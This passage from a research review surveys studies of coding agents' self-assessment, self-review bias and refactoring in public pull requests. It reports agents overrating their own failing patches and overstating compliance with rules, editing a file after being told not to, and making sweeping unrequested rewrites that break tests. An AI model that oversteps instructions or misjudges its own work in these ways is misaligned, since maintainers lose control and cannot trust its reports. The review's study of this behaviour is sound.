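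One study tested 14 open models on 777 bugs in JavaScript and TypeScript projects, counting a fix as correct if it matched the developer's. It used the models' token probabilities to forecast whether each fix was correct, then recalibrated the forecasts. Forecasts based on the average token probability fell into at most three of ten confidence bands, so nearly every fix had a similar forecast. Forecasts based on the least certain token covered five to nine bands, with a calibration error of only 0.04 to 0.07. A reviewer could use forecasts like these to decide which fixes to read first, but producing them requires access to token probabilities and a set of past fixes with known results.

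Siddiq and colleagues also reduced the calibration error of the security estimates by 31% to 39% by keeping only the programs that passed their functional tests.

| Model | Calibration error, all programs | Calibration error, working programs | Programs discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.464 | 0.294 | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.252 | 0.153 | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 0.413 | 0.286 | 86.0% |

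Some of this improvement probably comes from removing the mismatch between the question and the scoring. The filter also discarded a large share of the programs, though a team would anyway have to fix or reject programs that don't work.

A model that can identify suspect code may still be unable to fix it. Siddiq and colleagues recalibrated the models' confidence, picked out programs with less than a 50% chance of being secure, and gave each model up to three attempts to repair its own. At most 2.39% of these programs became secure. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen also broke about 70% of the programs that had worked before. No model succeeded when a repair required replacing an unsafe function. The models usually kept the function and added superficial checks around it. The researchers conclude that confidence is best used to decide what a person should review first.

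### Reports of compliance

A supervisor also depends on an agent's account of whether it followed instructions. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, Tang (2026) gave models 12 programming tasks with six rules each, such as which library to use or avoid. One model designed the program, another wrote it, and a third checked it against the rules. A separate program then scored the code. The experiment produced 247 complete runs and 1,482 rule checks.

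Tang claims in the abstract that models "systematically overestimate" their compliance, but the evidence is weak. Claude Opus, acting as the checker, put compliance at 96.3%, while the scoring program put it at 95.0%. When they disagreed, Opus was more lenient 29 times and stricter 11 times. Tang excluded results showing a much larger gap for a DeepSeek model because the gap came from a technical fault in which all 18 output files were identical.

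Even the small gap for Opus may not be real. Tang first counted 73 violations, or 95.1% compliance, then found errors in the scoring program and reduced the count to 47, or 96.8% compliance, which is slightly above Opus's estimate. The 95.0% figure therefore seems to predate the corrections, and Opus may have been right in some of the cases where it was scored as lenient. Opus was also checking code from an earlier stage, so the result doesn't show how models report on their own work, where they may be biased.

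There is better evidence that models sometimes break rules they understand when those rules go against their habits. They followed ordinary rules more than 99% of the time, but rules against their usual approach only 90.5% of the time. One task banned a common way of styling web pages, and the models used it in 19 of 21 runs. In a later experiment, Tang banned Python's `urllib` library. Opus avoided it for network connections but used part of it to parse web addresses in all nine runs. Tang reports that models sometimes stated a rule correctly in their plans and then broke it in the code.

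An agent may likewise say in its plan that it will leave a public interface alone or avoid unrelated refactoring. This shows that the agent registered the instruction, but a reviewer has to read the changed code to see whether the agent followed it. A simple program can check a rule as specific as a ban on a library.

### Judging correctness and judging design

These studies all compare a model's assessment with something researchers can check, such as a test result, a successful attack or a list of rules. No test can determine whether code needs refactoring, because that depends partly on future changes. An agent could be well calibrated about whether `shipping_cost` still returns the right prices after an extraction but judge poorly whether the extraction was worth making, or the reverse.

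The closest result comes from another part of the study by Lin and colleagues, in which models revised code in response to 900 comments from human reviewers, some of them about maintainability. Even when confidence was based on the least certain token and then recalibrated, calibration error for most models was between 0.13 and 0.21, compared with 0.04 to 0.07 for bug fixes. Recalibrating separately for groups of similar revisions reduced the error, but the difference suggests that models are worse at predicting their own success on design changes than on bug fixes.

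The bug reports named a specific fault with few possible fixes, while a reviewer's comment could be as open-ended as a suggestion to think about a unified system. Lin and colleagues point out that a model may give a token a low probability because several edits would be acceptable, not because it is likely to be wrong. Refactoring can often be done in several acceptable ways. The scoring may also have contributed, because it counted a revision as correct only if it matched the developer's. Another possible factor is that the researchers fitted the recalibration on a different collection of reviews from the one they tested it on.

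None of the six studies compared an agent's rating of its own design with experts' ratings. Such a comparison would be useful, but experts disagree about design, so an agent that disagreed with one expert wouldn't necessarily be wrong.

A forecast about design is easier to score if it is about a specific future change. For example, an agent could predict that extracting `physical_weight` will let the next developer print the parcel's weight without copying the loop. Researchers could then check the forecast with a paired test like the one in SWE-Maintain.

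## How models review their own code compared with other code

A supervisor can ask for a review of the finished code instead of asking the agent how confident it is. The reviewer can be the agent itself, in the same conversation, or a new session of the same or a different model that hasn't seen that conversation. If any of these reviewers reliably caught mistakes, people would have less to check.

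### Why self-review might fail or succeed

A model reviewing its own code has the same gaps in knowledge as when it wrote the code. If it overlooked that a list could be empty, it may overlook it again. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human reviewers, concedes that a model may miss the kinds of vulnerability it tends to write. If the review takes place in the same conversation, the model can also see its earlier reasoning and may stick to choices it has already defended. It may also favour code in its own style.

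Checking code can be easier than writing it, because a single counterexample is enough to show that an algorithm is wrong, even though designing it may have taken many steps. A model that reviews its own code in a new session also can't see its earlier reasoning, so it has to work out what the code does from the code itself.

*Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tested the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex. After submitting a patch, the agent reviewed it and repaired any problems it found. Even with this review, the best model, Claude Opus 5, dealt with the hidden defect in only 35.85% of tasks. When the researchers told it what the defect was, it succeeded in 91.51%. Opus 5 could fix most of these defects but often didn't notice them. GPT-4 similarly missed refactorings until the prompt specified what to look for.

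### Rating a patch in the same conversation

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether models judge the same patch differently when it appears as their own earlier work. They used reported issues from real projects, choosing ones that a weaker model had failed to solve. Each model wrote a patch, and the project's tests showed whether it worked. The model then rated the patch's correctness in three settings:

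- in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message
- in the original conversation, with the patch as the model's previous reply
- in the same reply as the patch

Models gave the same patch higher ratings when it appeared as their own work, and the increase was larger for patches that failed the tests. This made the ratings less useful for distinguishing working patches from failing ones. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the probability that a working patch received a higher rating than a failing one was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply.

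When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, that probability was 0.99 even when the patch appeared as Sonnet's own reply. Showing a patch as the model's own reply therefore mattered mainly when the model had written it. Telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect, though the researchers tested this mostly with ratings of security risk.

A score of 0.99 is much better than reviewers achieved in the other experiments below. The models wrote these patches in one attempt, so the failures may have been unusually easy to spot. The researchers also didn't test long sessions in which an agent repeatedly edits and runs code. Still, starting a new conversation before asking for a review is an easy precaution.

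### Preference for a model's own style

Starting a new conversation doesn't change what kind of code a model prefers. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether models prefer their own solutions by showing them pairs of solutions to short Python problems without saying who wrote them. The models had to pick the better solution and were told to judge correctness first and ignore comments and formatting.

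In 75.2% of comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek also preferred Claude's solutions, so Claude's choices may not reflect strong favouritism. The researchers then removed comments, docstrings (short descriptions inside functions) and type annotations from the code, gave local variables neutral names, and standardised the formatting. These changes didn't affect whether the programs passed their tests.

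| Judge | Chose Claude's original solution | Chose Claude's solution after standardising |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.2% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.4% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 43.5% |

Claude's extra preference for its own solutions disappeared when the surface differences were removed. Much of that preference seems to have come from favouring documented code. When only one solution had a docstring, Claude chose that one 84% of the time. It also chose the documented solution 76% of the time when comparing Gemini's code with DeepSeek's, where neither solution was its own. DeepSeek, which writes short code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.

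Most of the judges were small or fast models, and the solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines. A stronger model reviewing a large change might behave differently.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, examined another way researchers can overestimate self-preference. A model that fails a problem may also be bad at judging answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer without favouring itself. The researchers therefore measured how strongly each judge preferred its own wrong answer over a better one, then replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer and measured again. They counted only the difference between the two measurements as self-preference.

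For example, on a set of Python problems, Llama 3.1 70B gave its own failing programs an average probability of 37.8% of being the better choice, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' failing programs. Across all the tasks, including ones without code, this comparison explained an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. But on the Python problems, seven of the 11 models still had a statistically significant preference for their own failing programs, ranging from 1.0 to 10.3 percentage points. All 11 models are old by current standards.

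### How placement and style can both matter

These results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Khullar and colleagues kept the patch the same and changed where it appeared, while Barkhordar and Thapa compared different programs with the author hidden. Suppose an agent splits `shipping_cost` in two and adds a docstring. If the agent reviews this change in the same conversation, it may overrate the code because it has just written it. That effect should shrink in a new session, but the agent may still prefer the new version for its docstring, whichever model wrote it.

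The effect of placement was strongest for a model's own patches, which suggests that models recognise their own work in some way. Yet when Barkhordar and Thapa showed models a single solution and asked whether they had written it, the models were right between 49% and 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Models may respond to familiar code without being able to identify it as their own, but neither experiment tested this.

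Other information in the prompt can also sway a model reviewing code. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) found in *Bias in the Loop* that cues, such as calling one option a refined version, changed which of two pieces of code a model chose, even though the code stayed the same. The cues improved accuracy when they favoured the better code and reduced it when they favoured the worse code. This matters for refactoring because an agent will usually describe its change as an improvement.

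Reviewers can make the same mistake with real projects. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), every model approved a faulty condition in Selenium, a tool for testing websites, because a comment and the pull request's description presented the code as correct. The agents rarely ran the code they reviewed, though running it might have shown that the description was wrong. A supervisor who wants an independent review could leave out the agent's summary and remove comments that praise or explain the change, though a reviewer needs the reasons given in some comments.

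### Review by another model

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 medium and hard programming contest problems. Each model then reviewed both its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run any code, and it returned either the original program or a corrected one.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failures fixed | Working programs broken |
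|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

Review by the other model improved GPT-5.5's results but worsened Claude's, most likely because Claude was much better at these problems. Claude could correct many of GPT-5.5's mistakes, whereas Claude's drafts contained few mistakes for GPT-5.5 to fix and many working programs that its changes could break. GPT-5.5 also gained a lot from reviewing its own drafts, so shared blind spots didn't make self-review useless. Claude's self-review raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.39 without improving the pass rate.

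Some of the gains may have little to do with finding bugs. In one fix the researchers examined, Claude only removed formatting marks that had prevented the test system from reading GPT-5.5's program. In one of the harmful reviews, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's working method for calculating medians with a new one that failed. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether the code needs any change before it starts writing, which an agent also has to decide before refactoring.

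*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested which planted errors each reviewer found. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Claude reviewed them in the original session and in new sessions, and GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed them separately. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the 150 planted errors.

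In the main comparison, one Claude review in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors and one GPT-5.4 review found 64, with 35 found by both. Together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews in new sessions together found only 64 (42.7%), so adding a GPT-5.4 review caught more errors than repeating the Claude review.

But GPT-5.4 found as many errors in one review as Claude did in two, so it may simply have been the better reviewer. Song's mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reviewing in a new session also gave no statistically significant improvement over reviewing in the original one. A second review in the original session was worse than the first, with fewer planted errors found and a larger share of false alarms.

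False alarms were common throughout. With the same prompt, only 31.5% of Claude's findings in new sessions and 27.5% of GPT-5.4's matched a planted error. Some of the unmatched findings may have been real faults that Claude had introduced by accident, but they still counted as false alarms. On the code alone, Claude had the best balance between finding errors and avoiding false alarms, while the other models did better on the tutorials.

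The data have serious problems. Song excluded one set of Claude reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files, so they might not have been genuine reviews. The remaining Claude records lack the original output, so nobody can check them properly. Because the errors were described in Korean and many of Claude's reviews were in English, the matching program may have undercounted the errors Claude found. The study gives some support to using two different models, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the difference between them.

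*RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of models that review code for computer chips, also advises teams to combine different models instead of asking the same one again.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

A reviewer that reports problems in everything will find most bugs, but people then have to investigate its false alarms. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 short problems. The models had to judge, without running the code, whether each solution met its written requirements.

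The researchers used three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table shows how often models rejected correct code on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems.

| Model | Answer only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
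| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |

Every model rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest. GPT-4o accepted no faulty programs, down from four, but rejected 120 correct ones, up from 43. Asking a model to supply a fix may encourage it to find something to fix. An agent asked to refactor a file could have the same problem, since the request suggests that the file needs work.

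Models may also review code better when they reason before giving a verdict. Jin and Chen's models gave the verdict before explaining it, so the explanation couldn't improve the verdict. In *RTLReviewBench*, asking for the reasoning first helped more than any other change the researchers tried.

When models mistakenly rejected working code, they usually claimed it was functionally wrong. Of the 4,190 mistaken rejections with explanations, models alleged a logic error in 48.2%, often without giving an input that would fail. In another 14.1%, they relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task. They rarely complained about readability or speed, so most of these rejections weren't over matters of taste. Some task descriptions may have been vague enough to justify doubt, but vagueness doesn't justify claiming that working code has a logic error.

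Newer models still have trouble telling correct programs from wrong ones. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3, review programs written by each of the ten. The researchers paired each wrong program with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong programs. The three OpenAI models were strict and rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. For every reviewer, the acceptance rate for correct programs was at most 15 percentage points higher than the rate for wrong ones.

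The researchers chose incorrect programs that rested on mistaken assumptions, which may be harder to notice than ordinary bugs. Reviewers with more information might also do better. But the false alarms alone would create a lot of work. If 90 of 100 changes are correct and a reviewer rejects half of the correct ones, someone has to look into 45 false alarms to find at most 10 faulty changes. Asking the reviewer for an input that makes the code fail, and then running the code on it, would settle many of these cases quickly.

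### Bugs and structure

Nearly all of this evidence concerns bugs. Khullar and colleagues, Xiang and colleagues, and Jin and Chen all used tests or known correct answers to decide whether a reviewer was right. Song's planted errors included false statements, inconsistencies and missing features, but not poor structure. Barkhordar and Thapa came closest to covering structure. They asked judges which of two solutions was better, but told them to put correctness first.

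*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites older studies in which about 75% of human reviewers' comments concerned maintainability, such as names, readability and structure. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether model reviewers give useful feedback on design.

A model's preferences may have more influence when it reviews design, since no test can show that a preference for longer or better documented code is wrong. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) suggests judging maintainability by later defects, the effort needed to revise the code and how often developers undo changes. It notes that evidence of this kind is much weaker than evidence on whether models complete a task.

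## Refactoring in agents' public pull requests and patches

Public GitHub projects provide some of this evidence because they record what an agent changed, whether the maintainers accepted it and whether someone later undid it. Researchers have used these records to check whether agents leave code in a structure that makes the next change harder, or restructure code that nobody wanted changed. Too much refactoring is easier to find because researchers can count the edits. To find too little, they need to compare the agent's work with something else, such as a developer's solution to the same problem.

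### What agents refactor in Java projects

Horikawa and colleagues examined 14,998 Java commits by agents in 1,613 public projects, excluding tutorials and toy examples. OpenAI Codex made 89.3% of the commits and Claude Code 0.6%, so the results mostly describe Codex as it was in 2025.

The researchers ran RefactoringMiner on the code before and after each commit. They counted a commit as deliberate refactoring if the tool found at least one refactoring and the commit message contained a phrase associated with refactoring. By this definition, 3,907 commits (26.1%) were deliberate refactoring. But the list of phrases is very broad. It includes every word that begins with "fix", "add" or "chang", so a commit with the message "Fix crash on empty orders" would qualify if the agent had also renamed a variable. GPT-4.1-mini later sorted the 3,907 commits by purpose and classified 446 as bug fixes.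 Excluding those lowers the share to 23.1%.

The table shows the purposes of the remaining commits next to those that human developers gave in an older study at Microsoft.

| Purpose | Agents' commits | Human developers |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 52.5% | 11.7% |
| Readability | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Reuse | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Removing duplication | 1.1% | 13.7% |

The gap in maintainability may come partly from the labels. GPT-4.1-mini had to assign each commit a single purpose based on the pull request's title, the commit message and the types of refactoring. The researchers found that "maintainability" was often a catch-all, and it was involved in 8 of the 12 disagreements between the two people who checked a sample. Agents also write many of the commit messages, and "improve maintainability" describes almost any refactoring. The low figure for duplication is more informative because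 it fits the results of SlopCodeBench, where agents kept copying code instead of sharing it.

Horikawa and colleagues then measured how the refactorings changed the code. Refactorings that altered both a method's signature (its name, inputs and output) and its body, such as Extract Method, had the largest effect. In the median case, the class lost about 15 lines and the combined complexity of its methods fell by about 2. Changes inside a method shortened it slightly, and changes to signatures alone made almost no difference.

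These figures cover only the class the agent refactored. If an agent moves 80 lines into a new class, the old class looks better but the project is no smaller. The researchers acknowledge this and don't claim that whole projects improved.

The median commit left the number of code smells unchanged. On average, though, commits reduced the count by 6.6 design smells and 32.9 smaller ones, so a few commits must have removed a great many. Cedrim and colleagues found that human refactoring seldom lowers smell counts either, so this result doesn't show that agents choose worse refactorings than people do.

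### How the revised results differ from the first version

Horikawa and colleagues reported a much sharper contrast between agents and people in the first version of their study, from November 2025, than in the revised version. In the same commits, they counted 15,451 refactorings for the first version and 51,412 for the revised one.

| | First version | Revised version | Human refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
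| High-level (signature only) | 43.0% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Medium-level (signature and body) | 21.2% | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Low-level (body only) | 35.8% | 27.6% | 24.4% |
| In commits that don't mention refactoring | 53.9% | 36.6% | not given |

In the revised figures, the gap between agents and people in low-level refactoring shrank from 11.4 percentage points to 3.2, which the researchers now describe as slight. The two most common refactorings are still small: renaming a variable (7.6%) and changing a variable's type (6.8%). But the revised figures give little support to the idea that agents tidy details while people improve the design. High-level refactorings also aren't necessarily ambitious, since renaming a method counts as high-level while extracting one counts as medium-level.

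Other researchers have cited the older figures. Tian and colleagues, for example, mention the 15,451 refactorings and contrast agents' low-level edits with human developers' more varied structural changes. They also cite a separate comparison of 86 Java projects, in which agents mostly changed annotations, which are labels such as `@Test` that give other tools information about the code.

Horikawa and colleagues report the same metric changes, to two decimal places, in both versions, even though they grouped the changes by type of refactoring and the number of refactorings more than tripled. They may not have recalculated the changes. The human percentages come from an earlier study, so the people and the agents were not doing the same tasks.

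### Who decided to refactor

None of these figures show whether an agent judged that code needed refactoring. Suppose a commit renames `w` to `weight` throughout a project. The developer may have asked for the new name, or may have asked for a bug fix and got the rename as well. The project's instructions for agents may require descriptive names, or the developer may have renamed the variable by hand before committing the agent's work. The commit could look the same in all four cases.

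Horikawa and colleagues accept that they can't tell how much people contributed, and describe their subject as refactoring by people and agents together. They suggest that discussions in pull requests could show who started a refactoring. But developers often instruct the agent in a private session that GitHub doesn't record.

Written instructions can cause an agent to make large changes, and someone who sees only the commit might conclude that the agent had judged the old design to be poor. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested what happens when AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions, no longer matches the code. In 20 of 80 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those runs. In one project, Codex CLI replaced a set of named values called `Column` with plain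 text, which broke tests that relied on `Column`. Claude Code never rewrote existing code in this way, and Codex CLI stopped doing so when the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the code.

### Refactoring while fixing bugs and adding features

Tian and colleagues could learn more about agents' own choices to refactor, because none of the 128 Java issues in their study was primarily a request for refactoring. The agents' patches came from three agent frameworks (software that lets a model use tools or guides it through fixed steps), each running 12 models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After removing empty or unusable patches, the researchers had 3,691.

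Agents refactored in 21.4% of these patches, compared with 36.7% for developers. Developers also made more refactorings per solution, averaging 1.75 to the agents' 0.66. Among the agent frameworks, SWE-agent refactored in 25.9% of its patches and OpenHands in 14.7%.

The researchers also checked whether agents and developers refactored on the same issues. Their counts give these rates:

| Developer's solution to the issue | Agents' patches | Agents' patches with refactoring |
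|---|---|---|
| Included refactoring | 1,340 | 29.7% |
| No refactoring | 2,351 | 16.7% |

The agents left out refactoring in about 70% of the cases where the developer had included it, and added it in about 17% of the cases where the developer had not. If the developers' choices were right, both were mistakes. The agents refactored more often when the developer had, so they seem to have responded to the task to some extent. But an agent could refactor something different from the developer and still count as agreeing. It could also find a fix that needed no refactoring and be counted as having missed a refactoring.

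Agents most often used Extract Variable, which names part of a longer expression, while developers most often used Extract Method. Tian and colleagues also describe agents' refactorings as more diverse, with 73 types in the agents' patches and 46 in the developers'. This probably reflects sample size, since the agents' sample had 2,429 refactorings and the developers' had 224. *Evaluating Autonomous Coding Agents for Code Refactoring and Maintainability* (Joshi, 2026) compared agents and people across 321,986 pull requests and found that agents' refactorings were less diverse.

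### When agents change too much

Tian and colleagues begin with two public pull requests, separate from the 3,691 patches. In `balatro-rs`, the task in the issue was to remove three lines of unused code. The agent produced 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files, and the developers compared the effect to a buffer overflow, a serious type of security flaw. In `celestia-core`, the task was to raise a time limit in an unreliable test. The agent added so much extra code that the developers told it "defensive coding is not required in test code" and asked for the smallest possible change.

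Agents don't always leave code alone when told to. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a maintainer who told an agent, "Don't edit this file at all". The agent's next revision still contained some of its changes to the file, so the maintainer had to ask it again to undo them all.

These striking cases don't show how often agents go too far. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) gives a rate, although it isn't specific to refactoring. Developers in that study worked through issues with an agent, which changed the code after 38% of the prompts that hadn't asked for any code changes.

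*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) repeatedly asked five models to refactor 60 codebases, and all five kept editing after the code needed no further changes. The models often decided to stop, then resumed when the user asked again. Most of their edits were superficial rewrites that made the code longer without improving it.

The users in this experiment asked for refactoring, so it tests whether agents can refuse, not whether they restructure code unprompted. It still matters for supervision, because a developer who asks an agent whether anything else needs improving will probably get more edits and can't treat them as evidence that the code needed work.

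### Refactoring and failure to compile

Unrequested refactoring gives reviewers more to read and may make a patch less likely to compile. Tian and colleagues compared patches with and without refactoring, adjusting for the model, the framework, the difficulty of the issue, the size of the patch and its overlap with the developer's solution. The odds that a patch compiled were 58% lower if it contained refactoring. For example, if half of the patches without refactoring compiled, only about 30% of otherwise similar patches with refactoring would. The researchers found no clear link between refactoring and whether a patch resolved the issue.

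Patches with refactoring at the level of whole methods, such as adding an input, were less likely to compile and less likely to resolve the issue. Patches with refactoring that removed something, such as an input or an annotation, had 2.5 times the odds of compiling and 4.6 times the odds of resolving the issue. Tian and colleagues suggest that removing unnecessary code helps agents. But only 114 patches contained a removal, and removing something may have been the right solution to some of the issues.

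In one example from Jackson, a Java library for reading and writing data, the successful patches added a second version of the `deserialize` method, with three inputs rather than two. One failed patch added the third input to the existing version instead. Java still required the two-input version, so the code no longer compiled.

RefactoringMiner recorded the extra input as refactoring, but the agent had made a mistake while trying to add the feature. In a patch for Gson, another Java library, an agent overwrote the start of a source file with an unrelated test class, and RefactoringMiner recorded this as moving a class. The program identifies refactorings by the form of the change, regardless of whether the agent meant to improve the structure. Part of the link between refactoring and failure therefore comes from mistakes agents made while attempting the task itself. The comparison can't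 show how many of these patches would have compiled if the agents had left the structure alone.

### RefUntangle

Tian and colleagues also tried to repair the patches with a program called RefUntangle, which works in two steps:

1. A language model reads the issue, the patch and a list of the refactorings in it. It judges whether each one is necessary for resolving the issue and whether it is safe. It marks unnecessary refactorings for removal and unsafe but necessary ones for repair, and keeps the rest.
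2. The model rewrites the patch according to those decisions.

The researchers ran RefUntangle with DeepSeek-V3.2 and again with Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek classified 46% of the refactorings as unnecessary, and Gemini 58%. The gap was wider for patches containing at least one unnecessary or unsafe refactoring, where DeepSeek flagged 71.3% of patches and Gemini 50.4%. The researchers didn't check these classifications against a large set of human judgements, and they accept that such judgements could be subjective even for experienced developers. Nobody has therefore established how much of the refactoring was really unnecessary.

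| Model | Patches rewritten | Compiled before | Compiled after | Issues newly resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 476 | 19.75% | 29.62% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 18.92% | 47.03% | 16 |

Tian and colleagues average these results and report that the share of patches that compile rose from 19.3% to 38.3%. Both figures cover only the patches RefUntangle rewrote, not agents' patches in general. It rewrote a patch only if the patch contained refactoring, the model had flagged it and it hadn't already resolved the issue. Patches that resolve an issue have to compile, so leaving them out lowers the starting rate.

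With each model, RefUntangle also stopped six patches from compiling that had compiled before, far fewer than the 53 it repaired with DeepSeek and the 110 it repaired with Gemini. But the researchers compared the rewritten patches only with the originals, and a model told simply to make the code compile, without any analysis of refactoring, might have done as well. In the Gson patch, all the tests passed after RefUntangle deleted the stray test class and kept the new feature, but a reviewer who knew nothing about refactoring would probably have deleted that class too.

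The researchers advise developers to get the fix working before refactoring. Horikawa and colleagues similarly recommend putting refactoring in separate commits or pull requests. Either way, a reviewer can reject the refactoring and keep the fix.

### What maintainers accept and revise

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied how maintainers treated 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. For comparison, they collected 567 pull requests that the same developers made without an agent in the same projects, going back to April 2024 where necessary.

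| | With Claude Code | Without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 83.8% | 91.0% |
| Revised before merging (share of those merged) | 45.1% | 41.5% |
| Refactoring among its purposes | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| More than one purpose | 39.9% | 12.2% |

The last two rows come from samples of about 200 merged pull requests in each group.

Claude Code's merged pull requests were revised only slightly more often than those made without an agent (45.1% versus 41.5%), and the revisions involved similar numbers of commits, lines and files. Maintainers rejected noticeably more of Claude Code's pull requests. Watanabe and colleagues attribute this mainly to the project's circumstances, such as someone having another solution or the pull request being too large, and less often to faults in the code.

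Among the Claude Code pull requests that needed revision, 47.7% needed bug fixes and 27.1% needed refactoring, so roughly one in eight of all merged Claude Code pull requests had some refactoring after the agent first submitted them. This could mean that Claude Code had structured the code poorly. But the researchers classified revisions only for Claude Code's pull requests, so it is unclear whether other pull requests needed refactoring as often.

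The share with refactoring as a purpose is compatible with Tian and colleagues' finding that agents refactored less than people, because an agent can do a lot of refactoring on request and still do little on its own initiative. Developers chose which jobs to give Claude Code, and they seem to have given it a lot of refactoring. Tian and colleagues looked at tasks where refactoring was not the main request.

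Pull requests with several purposes can be harder to review, since the reviewer has to work out which edits are supposed to change behaviour. But many of Claude Code's combinations were probably helpful, because the most common ones paired new tests with a feature, a bug fix or a refactoring.

### What happens after merging

Developers may revert, or undo, a change after accepting it. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days to see how often this happened. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025 and cover all kinds of work, not just refactoring.

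| Made by | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 96 |
| Human developers | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin differed from human developers by more than chance could easily explain. The Claude Code result is based on only 267 pull requests. Kraishan acknowledges that the differences between agents may also reflect the work people gave them. For example, a team might use one agent for small test changes and another for new features.

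The comparison with people is weaker than it looks because many of the agents' changes were in projects with no human pull requests to compare. The human pull requests all came from 810 projects where agents had also worked, but only 9,750 of the 33,596 agent pull requests in the full collection came from those projects. Kraishan detected reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the file that the pull request had changed most. That method could count a commit that undid someone else's change to the same file, and it misses cases where a developer rewrote the code without saying so in the commit message.

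Kraishan also measured how much later work the code attracted, using the number of later commits to that file:

churn = 100 × later commits ÷ lines changed in the pull request

Claude Code had the lowest median churn, 0.5, compared with 5.3 for human developers. Most of that difference comes from dividing by pull request size. If a file receives three later commits, churn is 5.8 for a 52-line pull request and 0.6 for a 495-line one. Before this adjustment, the difference between Claude Code and human developers was negligible. The measure is therefore little evidence that Claude Code's work is easier to maintain, and it doesn't suggest that the work is harder to maintain.

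Joshi reached less favourable conclusions about agents. The study covered ten agents and four languages, and followed code for up to two months after merging. Agents refactored less often than people, but each refactoring tended to affect a larger region of code, especially in less popular projects. After merging, code that agents had modified was more likely to contain smells and was changed again more often. Other maintainability metrics were broadly similar for agents and people.

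The two studies may disagree about later changes because they covered different projects and measured those changes differently. Kraishan included only projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), where reviewers may be stricter, and counted commits to a whole file. Joshi included less popular projects and tracked the regions agents had modified. If agents often leave small problems in the lines they touch, Joshi's method is more likely to detect them.

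### Finding each mistake in public records

Joshi's results suggest that the same agents may refactor too rarely and change too much when they do refactor. Public records can't show how common either mistake is, because both are hard to detect, for different reasons.

A researcher can't recognise excessive refactoring without knowing what the developer wanted. That was clear in `balatro-rs`, where the issue mentioned three lines, but it isn't clear when the instructions were private. Public records probably also understate the problem, because a developer who sees an agent rewriting half the project can stop it or discard the result before opening a pull request.

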